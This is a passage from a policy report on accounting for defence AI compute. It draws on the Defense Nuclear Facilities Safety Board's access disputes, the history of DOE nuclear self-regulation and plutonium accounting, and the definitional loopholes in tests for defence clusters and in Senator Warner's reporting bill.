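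Before leaving, Summers delegated some of the Board's powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the Energy Department. Inspectors stayed at their sites. During the lapse in federal funding for fiscal 2026, the department furloughed most of NNSA's federal staff, while contractors continued nuclear operations. The Board kept up its oversight throughout, according to its April 2026 letter (DNFSB 2026).

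Delegation could not make up for the missing members. GAO warned in September 2025 that after a year without a quorum the Board would "essentially" be able to offer only non-binding advice, and could neither issue formal recommendations nor hold hearings. The year ran out at the end of January 2026. A secretary could always reject the Board's recommendations, but the Board has now lost its power to make the secretary reply in public. Its latest recommendation, on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, dates from January 2024.

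The White House told Malone in 2025 that it was interviewing possible nominees. That November, the inspector general for the Board found that the Senate had received no nominations. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) described Lee as the lone member in July 2026, and a campaigner's post on nuclear-news, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), still counted one member in late August.

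#### Refusals in 2026

The access dispute returned while the Board was short of members. In July 2025, the Board told Congress that the department had not refused it anything in the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025). In January 2026 it reported delays but no formal refusals. By 10 July, it had reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026).

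Many of the refusals followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026 to the department's field offices. In it, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's clean-up office wrote that the Board is an advisory agency with no enforcement powers and no authority to direct operations. They told staff to withhold drafts, and to hold off on any request they thought might exceed the Board's authority and refer it to headquarters and the lawyers.

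NNSA cut off the Board's staff from databases and safety meetings at the Nevada site, where it runs underground experiments with nuclear material. It resumed sending some reports and schedules, but blacked out whatever it classed as unrelated to defence nuclear facilities. It stopped the weekly highlights report at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. At Pantex, it paused a Board review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, saying it had to check whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction, and four months later it had given no answer.

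Eight refusals are few compared with 3,000 documents a year, but several of them ended a regular supply of information, such as a standing call or a recurring schedule. Each of those denied the Board much more than one document.

The department's case has some merit. Many buildings at a weapons site have nothing to do with nuclear material, and the Board has no authority over them. McConnell and Sosson also argued that the president and the secretary have a right to confidential advice, and that the Board's staff had sometimes asked for more than the law allows. The Board has the better argument about drafts, because Congress amended the law after the department had taken the same position in 2018. The blacked-out reports are harder to judge, because only the department knows what it blacked out.

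Some department officials cited the Board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering its requests. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the Board has. When she reported to Congress in July, the secretary had still not answered her letter of 29 April. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, called the refusals "existential" for the Board and said Congress would have to step in again. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that in late November the Board still lacked full access in Nevada.

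This evidence shows that an advisory board can lose much of its access within a few months without any change in the law, but not that the plants have become more dangerous. Bawden told Malone in 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence of safety eroding while the Board lacked a quorum, though she called the worry rational.

### Independence from the president

Congress usually tries to make a board independent by giving its members fixed terms and limiting the president's power to dismiss them. The Supreme Court has now removed most of the limits on dismissal. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and his letters gave none of those reasons.

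On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the dismissals were lawful and the limit was unconstitutional. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the Court overruled nearly all of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts left one exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the Constitution lets Congress limit the grounds for dismissal, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

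An advisory board has a stronger claim to that exception than the FTC had, because it makes no rules, brings no cases and gives no orders. McConnell and Sosson made much the same point for a different purpose when they told field staff that the Board only advises. But Congress placed the Board inside the executive branch, and the Board investigates accidents and requires reports from a government department, which a court could call executive power. The Justices did not have to settle that question in a case about the FTC.

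The ruling matters just as much for a registry body that can give orders. Fining an agency or ordering it to register a cluster is plainly an executive act, so the president could probably dismiss the officials who did it. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the same protection from dismissal as the FTC's, and that protection is unlikely to survive. Congress may therefore have to choose between a body with enforcement powers and one whose members it can protect.

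#### Empty seats

The Safety Board's history suggests that unfilled vacancies are a greater danger than dismissal. Its membership collapsed without a president firing anybody, because members resigned or their terms ended and two successive presidents failed to replace them in time.

Part of the trouble is arithmetical. Each seat carries a five-year term that starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB praises former Acting Chair Summers* (2025) reports that Summers and Lee each waited about two years between the White House's first call and confirmation. Lee took her seat almost two years into the term, which left her about three. Suppose that one term ends each year and every successor arrives two years late:

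5 seats × (3 years served ÷ 5 years) = 3 members

The Board would then have exactly a quorum and would lose it if one member resigned. GAO's figures show a similar situation. The Board had five members in 2017, a low of three in each year from 2019 to 2022, and a low of two in 2023.

Until the fiscal 2020 act, members could stay on after their terms ended, which gave the board some protection against vacancies. Congress stopped this in most cases, partly to replace members who had fallen out badly with one another. A member may now stay on only to preserve a quorum. The board had no quorum when Summers's term ended, so he had to leave.

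A new board could avoid some of this. Congress could let members serve until a successor arrives, or set the quorum as a majority of the members in office. It could also let the senior staff issue formal recommendations whenever the board cannot. These changes would let the board keep working through a long delay in nominations, though they would not make a president nominate anyone.

Congress could go further and put the board in the legislative branch, alongside GAO. Giving advice requires no executive power, so the board could sit there, and the president could not fire its members or leave seats empty. But the board would probably get less access to information. Intelligence agencies already argue with other parts of the executive branch over what to share, and they would have a new ground for refusing inspectors who worked for Congress.

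### How a board for defence clusters would work

A law modelled on the Safety Board's would give a board of five cleared experts in computing and auditing the right to inspect defence clusters above the registry's size threshold. Its staff would carry out the same spot checks and supplier comparisons as outside auditors, and might keep resident inspectors at the largest centres. Each year the board would tell the registry body how much of the reported total it had confirmed. It would publish its recommendations without place names and send the full versions to cleared members of Congress. The defence secretary would have 45 days to reply in public.

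Advice suits counting better than it suits safety. When the Safety Board recommends a new fire-protection system, nothing improves until the secretary agrees to install it. A board that has counted a cluster can report the number whether or not the agency likes it, and even a refusal of access produces information. Take the earlier example of a defence total of 110,000 chips, and suppose that inspectors counted 88,000 and that agencies kept them out of the sites holding the rest:

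110,000 − 88,000 = 22,000 unconfirmed

22,000 ÷ 110,000 = 20%

The registry body would know that a fifth of the total rested on the agencies' word, and it could treat the national figures accordingly.

Even a well-drafted law would leave some disputes over the board's jurisdiction open. An agency could say that a cluster was part of a weapon, or belonged to a contractor's civilian business, and was therefore outside the board's jurisdiction. Congress has told the Energy Department that the Safety Board decides what access the board needs, but the department's field staff still refer doubtful requests to their own lawyers. A board without enforcement powers could report such a dispute but not settle it.

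The board also could not compel an agency to reveal a cluster it had left out of the account. Even if suppliers' records pointed to one, the agency could refuse to let inspectors in, and they could not threaten it with a fine or court order. The registry body could not force access either, because the board's advice would give it no authority over the cluster.

Public pressure would probably be weaker too. People who live near Hanford or Los Alamos have a personal reason to read the Safety Board's weekly reports, because contamination could reach their drinking water, and local campaigners and newspapers follow the reports too. A miscounted cluster poses no such risk. Where the existence of a site is secret, the board could publish little more than a percentage, and the defence secretary could reject a recommendation that hardly anyone outside the committees could read.

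## How the US nuclear weapons complex has regulated itself

The Safety Board can only advise because Congress left authority over the nuclear weapons plants with the Energy Department, which runs them. The department and its predecessors have written and enforced most of their own safety rules since 1946, and their plutonium accounts go back to 1944. Defence agencies have published nothing comparable about their compute, so the weapons complex offers the best evidence on whether such an agency can regulate its own sites and count what they hold.

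### What the law leaves to the department

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb laboratories. It made nuclear weapons and also decided whether it was making them safely. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies and authorised the commission to set requirements to protect life and property. Joseph DiNunno, who had served on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and before that worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, points out in *Regulation of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2002) that the commission did not at first have to set any.

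Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating companies, while the weapons sites went to a body that became the Energy Department in 1977. Weapons plants have therefore lacked the independent safety regulator that companies handling plutonium have had since the split.

Private contractors run the plants, so the department regulates companies that it hires and pays. Since 1988 the contractors have had to follow its nuclear safety rules as a condition of the government's promise to cover their liability for accidents. By 2002 the department had also signed agreements on safety terms with the contractors at all its high-hazard defence plants. DiNunno calls these agreements the equivalent of licences, but the department signs them as a customer that needs the contractors' work.

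Congress has put a few of the department's sites under the NRC or under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers in most American industries. In 1999 the main arrangements were as follows, according to GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) and NRC (1999):

| Energy Department facilities | Civilian regulator of nuclear or worker safety |
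|---|---|
| Spent-fuel stores at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado and in Idaho | NRC licence |
| Uranium mill tailings sites in Colorado | NRC regulation |
| Enrichment plants in Ohio and Kentucky, on lease to a company | NRC certificate, OSHA inspections |
| Planned plant for mixed-oxide reactor fuel, planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada | NRC to license |
| Nearly everything else, including weapons plants and national laboratories | None |

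The last row includes ten science laboratories that do no weapons work. National security was the original reason for the exemption, but Congress exempted the agency rather than its secret work, so the exemption also covers a good deal of research that doesn't need it. The drafters of a registry could easily make the same mistake by exempting an agency by name.

GAO counted 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 of the department's sites. DiNunno cites the department's own 1996 count of about 551. The two figures presumably use different definitions of a facility, and a change of definition caused similar trouble in the Pentagon's count of data centres.

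Environmental law is the large exception to self-regulation. According to GAO, the department paid little attention to the environment until it lost a lawsuit in 1984. The EPA and the states now regulate most of its pollution and clean-up, apart from certain radioactive waste and radioactive releases to water.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Contractors at Hanford made much of the plutonium for American weapons. By 1994 they had written off 1.1 tonnes of it as waste, more than any other site, because they judged it too difficult or too expensive to recover. Sites across the complex usually sent such waste to places like settling ponds, burial grounds, tanks and cribs, which are underground structures that let liquid drain into the soil. The Department of Energy's accountants called these discharges "normal operating losses", and contractors could contaminate the ground without breaking the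 department's rules.

The department later found it had underestimated some of the waste. By 2009 it had raised its estimate of the plutonium in Hanford's high-level waste tanks by 0.4 tonnes, or 84%. Its own advisory committee had concluded in 1995 that the contamination across its sites, and the cost of cleaning it up, gave "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". The committee also found that officials had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny.

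Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium parts for warheads. FBI agents raided the plant in June 1989 to investigate possible environmental crimes. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Plutonium Could Build 7 Bombs, U.S. Says* (1990) reported that officials disclosed the following March that 62 pounds (28 kg) of plutonium had collected in the plant's air ducts over 38 years. A department spokesman said the plutonium endangered neither workers nor the public, and that he would have expected more after so long.

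Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) heard the evidence from the raid. The jurors accused the department's regional managers of ignoring signs of environmental problems, and said the department was still tolerating violations in 1992. A grand jury does not hear a defence, so these are accusations, not trial findings.

The jurors criticised the outside regulators almost as harshly. They called the EPA and Colorado's health department "lax and ineffective" and said the state had known about violations before the raid. The state's own inspection files contained the evidence that started the criminal investigation, but it took a body with no working relationship with the plant to act on it. The case gives little support to the idea that external regulation cures neglect by itself, but it is a good reason to keep inspection records that other investigators can use.

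### Fifty years of plutonium accounts

The Department of Energy's *Plutonium*, a history published in 1996, gave the public the first full account of the government's plutonium stock. Most of the data came from the nuclear material database that the NRC also uses. The weapons side made hundreds of thousands of entries a year, and many records from before 1969 survive only as summaries.

| Plutonium, 1944 to September 1994 | Tonnes |
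|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 |
| Spent in wartime and in nuclear tests | 3.4 |
| Sent to waste | 3.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 |
| Consumed in reactors | 1.2 |
| Transferred to foreign countries | 0.7 |
| Radioactive decay and small write-offs | 0.4 |
| Transferred to US industry | 0.1 |
| Held in September 1994 | 99.5 |

The removals total 12.0 tonnes, which would leave 99.4 tonnes. The department attributed the extra 0.1 tonnes to rounding and to transactions that remained secret.

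An inventory difference is the gap between what the books say should be present and what a physical count finds. At 2.8 tonnes, it came to 2.5% of all the plutonium acquired. That sounds small until one converts it into weapons. If 28 kg would make seven bombs, as officials said of the Rocky Flats ducts, each bomb needs about 4 kg:

2,800 kg ÷ 4 kg = 700 bombs

#### Why the gap need not mean theft

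Nobody weighs plutonium as it forms inside a reactor. The operators calculate how much the fuel should contain, and that estimate goes into the books. Suppose they calculate 500 kg when the true amount is 485 kg. A chemical plant then recovers 475 kg, measures 5 kg in its waste and leaves another 5 kg stuck in its pipes:

500 − 5 − 475 = 20 kg missing

Of the 20 kg, 15 never existed and 5 are still in the building. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the same history, lists seven causes of this general kind, including residue in equipment, unmeasured spills, the difficulty of measuring plutonium mixed into waste, and recording and rounding errors.

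The pattern of the losses fits this explanation. About 68% of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when reactor calculations and measuring instruments were worse. The difference was also largest at the sites that handled the most material. But a thief would probably have preferred those sites and years too, so the pattern is only suggestive. The department said it investigated every difference and knew of no theft, though it accepted that a small difference could be due to theft.

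Better evidence came when contractors dismantled the old plants. In the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012), the difference had fallen to 2.4 tonnes because crews had recovered 0.3 tonnes at Rocky Flats and 0.1 at Hanford. Of the 0.9 tonnes still unaccounted for at Rocky Flats, the department attributed 0.8 to waste that the plant sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s with its plutonium content understated. Another 1.1 tonnes were unaccounted for at Hanford, and the department gave no equally specific explanation for them.

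The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* is more cautious, noting that gaps in the first 25 years of records leave doubt about how much plutonium the government made. The 2012 update also seems to contain an error. It gives 0.1 tonnes for transfers abroad up to 1994 and 0.7 tonnes for US industry, the reverse of the 1996 figures. The total is unaffected, so checking it alone would not reveal the reversal.

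Congress's auditors at GAO did occasionally examine the nuclear material accounts. *Alleged Missing Nuclear Material From DOE's Rocky Flats Weapons Production Plant* (1980) followed an allegation that weapons-grade material had disappeared. They found that an unusually large amount was unaccounted for in June 1980, but found no evidence that anyone had removed it. Because the accounts alone could not rule out theft, the auditors had to look for other signs of it, such as a breach of security.

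#### The missing computers

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium. They do not stick to pipes or decay, and they usually carry serial numbers, so the physical causes of inventory differences would not apply to a cluster. An unexplained gap in a defence agency's chip inventory would have to come from bad bookkeeping, concealment or theft.

Rocky Flats also kept an inventory of ordinary property, which is a closer comparison for a compute registry. According to GAO's *Department of Energy*, $12.8 million of government property was missing from the plant in 1993, and staff could not physically locate another $16.5 million worth. The missing items included forklifts and thousands of pieces of computer-related equipment. The contractor had no written procedures for managing property, although the department's rules required them, and somebody had deleted entire records from the property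 database.

The Department of Energy did not make the earlier contractor, Rockwell, pay for $2.8 million of property missing in 1989, partly because the department's own office had underfunded property tracking. It also excused the next contractor, EG&G, for losses found in the 1991 inventory, because nobody was sure what had been on site when EG&G took over in 1990. GAO reported that the department did intend to determine liability for the 1993 losses.

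This weakness of self-regulation is unrelated to secrecy. A regulator that also sets the contractor's budget often shares the blame for a failure, which makes it awkward to punish anybody. A defence agency that hires a company to run its clusters would be in the same position. The handover problem would also recur unless the contract required the outgoing and incoming companies to count the machines together on the day of the handover.

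### The attempt to bring in outside regulators

In 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, announced that the department would seek external regulation of worker safety. A bill the next year would have required an NRC licence for every new nuclear facility the department built, but it never left committee. In January 1995 O'Leary appointed an advisory committee on nuclear safety. Its co-chairs were John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA.

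The committee reported that December. It wanted an existing body, either the NRC or a stronger Safety Board, to regulate nuclear safety at all the department's sites, with OSHA protecting most workers and the EPA continuing as before. Although the committee thought self-regulation had failed, it wanted the department, not a civilian regulator, to keep control of the safety of nuclear explosives and, at least at first, of security and safeguards, which include the plutonium accounts.

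A second group, all federal employees, worked out the details in 1996. It offered O'Leary two options. The NRC and the Safety Board could share the job permanently, at $50–60 million a year, or everything could move to the NRC over ten years, at $150–200 million. She chose the NRC in December 1996 and promised legislation, but left office before the department submitted any.

#### The pilot of 1997–99

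Her successor, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first. In November 1997 he and the NRC's chairman agreed on a two-year pilot of "simulated regulation" at six to ten sites. According to *Status Report of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Task Force* (Callan, 1997), NRC staff would judge each site against the standards they thought appropriate and inspect it as they would a company. They could not issue orders, but they would pass on serious findings for the department to correct.

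The first site was the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Inspectors spent a week there in December 1997, visited every major facility and began preparing a mock licence application. They found nothing that needed immediate correction. The organisers also sent more than 600 letters inviting people to a public meeting. About 50 people attended, including employees of the laboratories and agencies involved.

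Only two sites followed, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a storage basin for spent fuel at Savannah River in South Carolina. None of the three was heavily contaminated or had a reactor or weapons plant. GAO criticised the choice of sites in May 1998, while the pilot was still running, because reactors, weapons plants and contaminated sites were the reason for wanting external regulation. The department had also picked sites partly because their contractors were willing, and Berkeley's managers were confident of doing well.

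The cost figures show how little the pilot could settle. The NRC estimated that regulating Berkeley would take a fifth of one employee's time each year. If that were typical of all 34 sites:

34 × 0.2 = 6.8 staff

In 1995 the NRC had put the figure for the whole complex at 1,100 to 1,600.

#### Findings and retreat

The NRC sent its report to Congress in July 1999. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) testified that the pilot had found no significant issues that would impede regulation of similar non-defence sites. She said that the three sites would need few changes and that the department had overestimated the cost of the transition. She also thought that the department's own requirements, when its contractors followed them, generally made sites about as safe as the NRC's did. On that view, an outside regulator would mainly help by making sure that contractors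 followed the rules.

Dicus attached some conditions. Old buried contamination might need new rules, because the NRC normally expects a site to be fit for unrestricted use once its licence ends. The NRC would also need money, since it had fewer staff than at any time in 20 years. Its staff had found it easier to regulate a whole site than one building, because buildings share services such as emergency planning and waste handling. The same difficulty would probably arise in a data centre if a civilian inspector had authority over one hall but not the next, because both use the same power and network equipment.

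By 1999 the Department of Energy had changed its mind about external regulation. According to GAO's *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1999), the secretary now believed the costs would probably outweigh the benefits. GAO thought this conflicted with the results of the department's pilot, and noted that each of the last three secretaries had changed the policy.

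Congress tried again in the fiscal 2002 budget, telling the Department of Energy to plan the transfer of its ten science laboratories to outside regulators. GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002) describes the department as "neutral" and asking for another study, while the NRC and OSHA said they were ready to start. GAO also noted that Britain, France, Switzerland and Belgium all used outside regulators for contractor-run government science sites.

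Congress then strengthened self-regulation instead. A provision of the fiscal 2003 defence act, reproduced in Wifcon's *Worker Health and Safety Rules for Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, let the energy secretary fine contractors for breaking the department's own worker safety rules. Nearly ten years after O'Leary's announcement, the department still had no new regulator.

### The case against external regulation

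In the report Congress ordered in 1997, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) argued against moving the weapons plants to external regulation. DiNunno, who sat on O'Leary's advisory committee and dissented from its report, was one of the five members who signed. The Board had an interest in the outcome, because under O'Leary's plan it would have been absorbed into the NRC after ten years.

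#### Delay and litigation

The Board objected mainly that outside regulation could harm national security by delaying weapons work. An NRC licence can require formal hearings in which opponents take part, followed by court appeals. The Board cited a company that failed to get a licence for a proposed enrichment plant in Louisiana after several years of hearings. The Board thought that campaigners against nuclear weapons would use the same procedure to block new facilities, and that the NRC could overrule the president and Congress on a matter of defence by refusing the department a licence.

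DiNunno made the same argument four years later, citing the contractor cleaning up Rocky Flats, which had told Congress in 1998 that switching to the NRC could delay the site's closure by up to three years. The company had an interest in avoiding a second regulator, but the estimate is plausible for a site that was already going to be demolished.

The pilot could not test this objection, because it included no defence site and nobody could sue over a simulated licence. But the Board's own report contains some evidence against it. The Board denied that the department was really self-regulating, because the EPA and the states already regulated much of its work through permits and fines. It also reported that safety had improved over the past decade with "minimal disruption to national security missions". If both statements are true, outside regulators had been giving orders at weapons sites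 for years without stopping the work. The NRC's hearings could still have been more disruptive, so this weakens the Board's argument without refuting it.

#### Cost and results

The Board had spent about $127 million in nine years, or less than $15 million a year. The NRC estimated that regulating the whole complex would cost $150–200 million a year, at least ten times as much, though the complex included many sites that the Board does not oversee. The department's staff estimated that switching to the NRC would cost $3.9 billion in the best case and $7.4 billion in the worst. They assumed large gains in productivity for the lower figure, and Dicus disputed the department's figures for the sites that her own staff had examined.

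The Board also objected to one agency fining another, because the money would come out of the budget for fixing the problem. It argued that advice was working, since it had made 174 specific recommendations and no secretary had rejected one. That was a fair argument in 1998, but it is weaker now, because the department has since rejected a recommendation on its tritium plant and cut off some of the Board's access. The earlier record evidently depended heavily on secretaries' willingness to cooperate.

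DiNunno relied more on safety statistics. In 2000 the department and its contractors recorded 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours of work (roughly a year's work for 100 people), compared with 6.1 in private industry. Workers with measurable radiation exposure received an average of 0.079 rem, against a legal limit of 5 rem a year. He acknowledged that comparisons with other industries prove little, because the department's mix of work is unusual.

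The ten science laboratories, which Congress wanted to transfer first, compare less well with private laboratories. They averaged 1.6 cases with lost workdays per 200,000 hours worked between 1995 and 2001, while private research and testing firms had 0.5 in 2000.

Injury rates also don't measure the contamination that the weapons complex caused. In 1987 a Senate committee quoted a National Academy of Sciences finding that the contractors running the Department of Energy's production reactors lost no more than a tenth as many workdays to injuries as American industry did. By then the soil at Hanford was already contaminated. The department could protect its employees well, and publish good figures to prove it, while neglecting a harm that nobody required it to measure.

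#### The enrichment plants

The only full trial of outside regulation at large, old plants took place at the two enrichment plants in Ohio and Kentucky, which the department leased to a company. OSHA inspectors found more than 22,000 violations there. Most posed no serious danger, and the company, its workers and the unions agreed that many were not worth fixing. The department paid to correct the others.

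DiNunno thought the money would have been better spent on new equipment. The National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the case, concluded that the transfer had forced safety improvements at the Kentucky plant. It also found that the rules of OSHA, the NRC and the department overlapped, and that the contractor sometimes had to work out which agency's rules applied. The department's staff attributed as much as 16% of the plants' annual operating costs to regulation. Both sides could cite the trial, since outside inspectors found many faults that the department had tolerated, but regulating the plants this way was expensive.

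### Which lessons apply to compute

The argument about delay is much weaker for a registry than for a nuclear licence. A registry body would not decide whether an agency may build or run a cluster, so campaigners would have no licensing hearing to prolong. They could still sue for access to the entries, as workers did over Groom Lake. A registry would also avoid most of the NRC's estimated cost, because counting machines takes an inspector far less time than examining the design of a plutonium plant.

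Local contamination gave states a reason to sue the Department of Energy and to keep files on its plants. A model trained on a secret cluster could do its damage anywhere, so the agency running it might not face the same pressure from states, and its neglect of its own rules could last longer.

Contamination also leaves evidence. Crews could recover lost plutonium decades after it was written off, and the department could revise its accounts from what they found. If an agency scraps a cluster after five years and its account of that cluster was wrong, the only remaining proof would be in someone else's records.

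The most useful fact about the plutonium gap is probably its age. Two-thirds of it dates from the years when the department was building fastest and its measurements were worst. In 1996 Senator J. Bennett Johnston used similar reasoning against O'Leary's plan. He conceded that an outside regulator might have prevented much of the pollution had one existed at the height of the Cold War, but by 1996 the production plants had closed. Defence agencies are still adding compute, so a count that began now would cover most of the machines from the day they arrived.

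A registry body could run a trial first, but it would need a different design from the 1997 pilot, for which Berkeley volunteered because its managers expected to pass. If the body tested its procedures only on a university cluster that did a little unclassified defence work, it would learn how long the form takes to fill in, but not whether an intelligence agency would grant access. The trial would have to include at least one classified cluster and one agency that did not want to take part.

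## Where civilian compute ends and defence compute begins

Before a registry body could run a trial on a classified cluster, somebody would have to decide which clusters count as defence. Every arrangement except full coverage requires the same decision. It determines what the law leaves out under exclusion, what a defence account lists, and which sites an advisory board's inspectors may enter.

A drafter could separate civilian from defence compute by who owns a cluster, who operates it, who uses it, where it is or what it computes. When federal staff run government machines on a government site for secret work, all five criteria give the same classification. Once a contractor, a landlord or a second customer is involved, the criteria can conflict, and both companies and agencies can exploit this. A company may want its cluster classed as government to avoid reporting, while an agency may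 prefer to have its chips listed under somebody else's name.

### Five tests and how to get around them

Ownership is the easiest fact to document, because buying chips leaves a record, but it is also easy to change on paper. A company could sell a cluster to a cooperative agency, rent it back and go on training its own models there, and the machines would count as government property. An ownership test also puts every classified region that a cloud company owns on the civilian side, however secret the work. An agency that objected could exclude those machines from the registry only by buying them.

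Under an operator test, a cluster's status depends on who runs it from day to day. Contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories, so a literal version would classify some of the most secret computers in the United States as civilian. Drafters can fix this by also counting clusters that contractors run under government control as defence compute, but then they have to say how much control is enough. Otherwise, a company could offer an agency a veto over its maintenance schedule and claim to meet the test.

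Defining defence compute by who uses it comes closest to what most people mean by the term, and the European Union's AI and data-centre rules both rely partly on this test. The test needs a rule for machines that defence and civilian users share. If any defence use counts, a company can take a huge cluster out of the registry by signing one small contract, but if only exclusive defence use counts, an agency that wants to stay out of the registry has to rent a whole cluster even when it needs half.

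A minimum share would avoid both extremes, but officials would have to decide how to measure it. Suppose the armed forces buy a fifth of a company's 120,000 chips. They could hold 24,000 chips all year or take the whole cluster for 73 days:

24,000 × 365 = 8.76 million chip-days

120,000 × 73 = 8.76 million chip-days

The armed forces could use a fifth of a 120,000-chip cluster by holding 24,000 chips all the time or the whole cluster a fifth of the time. With the whole cluster, they could run a far larger training job at once, and a registry body that counted the defence chips on a single day would find either 120,000 or none.

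Location is the hardest test to cheat, in the narrow sense that nobody can fake where a building stands. But a government can lease its land to anyone, so a private company could build on a military base and stay outside the registry without doing any defence work. A classified region on a commercial campus would still be covered.

A test based on what a cluster computes would best fit the reasons for secrecy, but officials would struggle to apply it. Operators can switch chips between jobs in minutes, so officials would have to monitor the workload continuously, and the workload is what an agency is least willing to show them. Many jobs are also neither clearly civilian nor clearly defence work, since a model that finds buildings in satellite images can serve a census office or a targeting cell. In practice, the agency that classifies the work would decide which it is. It may decide wrongly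 even in good faith, as the Pentagon did with the four IT systems that its inspector general found were mislabelled as national security systems.

### Four invented clusters

Suppose a country has four large clusters of H100s, drawing 1.4 kW for each chip:

- The agency site has 20,000 chips (28 MW). An intelligence agency owns them and the land, and a contractor runs them.
- The classified region has 15,000 chips (21 MW). A cloud company owns and runs them on its commercial campus, solely for defence agencies.
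- The base centre has 50,000 chips (70 MW). A company leases land on an army base and runs the chips there for commercial customers.
- The shared cluster has 120,000 chips (168 MW). A company runs them on its own land and sells a fifth of the capacity to the armed forces.

The table applies each test literally and splits the shared cluster by use, which gives the defence side 24,000 of its chips.

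| Cluster | Chips | Owner | Operator | User | Location | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency site | 20,000 | Defence | Civilian | Defence | Defence | Defence |
| Classified region | 15,000 | Civilian | Civilian | Defence | Civilian | Defence |
| Base centre | 50,000 | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian | Defence | Civilian |
| Shared cluster | 120,000 | Civilian | Civilian | One-fifth defence | Civilian | One-fifth defence |
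| Defence chips | 205,000 in all | 20,000 | 0 | 59,000 | 70,000 | 59,000 |

The user test gives three different totals, depending on how it treats the shared cluster. If the law required exclusive use, the defence total would be 35,000. If any defence use were enough, it would be 155,000, about three-quarters of all the chips in the example. The user and work tests agree here, but they would give different totals if the agencies ran their payroll in the classified region, because payroll is defence use but not defence work.

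The worst errors in the national balance would come from using different tests on the two sides. Say that companies report every chip they own while the defence account lists every chip that defence agencies use. The classified region and a fifth of the shared cluster would then appear twice:

15,000 + 24,000 = 39,000 chips counted twice

An overcount of that size could hide 39,000 diverted chips. If the registry instead excluded everything on military land, while the defence account still listed only what defence agencies use, nobody would report the centre on the base, and officials would start looking for 50,000 chips that were running there lawfully. A mediocre test that both sides applied in the same way would probably do less harm than two good tests that didn't match.

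### Senator Warner's bill, clause by clause

The most detailed American attempt to separate civilian from defence compute is S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. It combines a tax change with a reporting requirement. Warner unveiled it on 21 July 2026 in a package of AI proposals, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

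#### The 25 MW threshold

The duty to report would fall on anyone who operates a "covered data center", which means one with a power demand of 25 MW or more. In H100s that comes to:

25,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 17,900 chips

The Commerce Department's 2024 threshold worked out at about 100,000 chips. Warner's threshold covers much smaller clusters, but because it is set in terms of power, a large centre that hosts only email and web pages would also have to report. He takes his definition of a data centre from a 2007 energy law and adds no rule for combining neighbouring buildings, so the operator of a 40 MW site might try to present it as two 20 MW centres.

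#### The dedicated federal centre

A "dedicated Federal data center" would not have to report. The bill defines it as one "owned and operated exclusively by or for the Federal Government", including the intelligence agencies. This definition combines the owner and operator tests and also requires exclusivity. Because "or for" covers contractors, the hypothetical agency site would qualify even though a private company runs it.

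The exclusion covers the entire federal government, regardless of secrecy, so a weather service's forecasting centre would be as exempt as an intelligence agency's data centre. It is less clear whether a cloud company's classified region is exempt. The company runs the region for the government but owns the machines as part of its own business, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether it owns them "for" anyone else.

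As under the European directive, no clause requires an operator to declare that it is using the exclusion, so a company that wrongly believed it was exempt, or pretended to, would send nothing. Federal officials could question electricity and water utilities, but only about matters that an operator must disclose, so the company could argue that the officials had no right to ask about an exempt site. A registry law could avoid this by requiring an agency head to certify each excluded cluster to the registry body, omitting its location if necessary.

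#### The dual-use centre

A "dual-use data center" is one that "provides services to both the Federal Government and 1 or more non-Federal interests". It is covered if it reaches 25 MW, but its operator would have to report only to the extent that the director of the White House budget office prescribed.

This clause is the weakest point in the bill. It accepts any federal customer and sets no minimum for the government's share, so a park service that rents a few servers could change the status of a 500 MW campus. The big cloud companies sell to federal agencies, so many of their largest centres might fall into this category without any planning. Other companies could qualify deliberately by finding a small federal customer. If the director never issued the standards, or issued narrow ones, the operators of all these centres would have few or no obligations. The budget office has a record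 of similar inaction, since it did not act on GAO's advice to keep thousands of federal data centres on an earlier list.

#### The co-located centre

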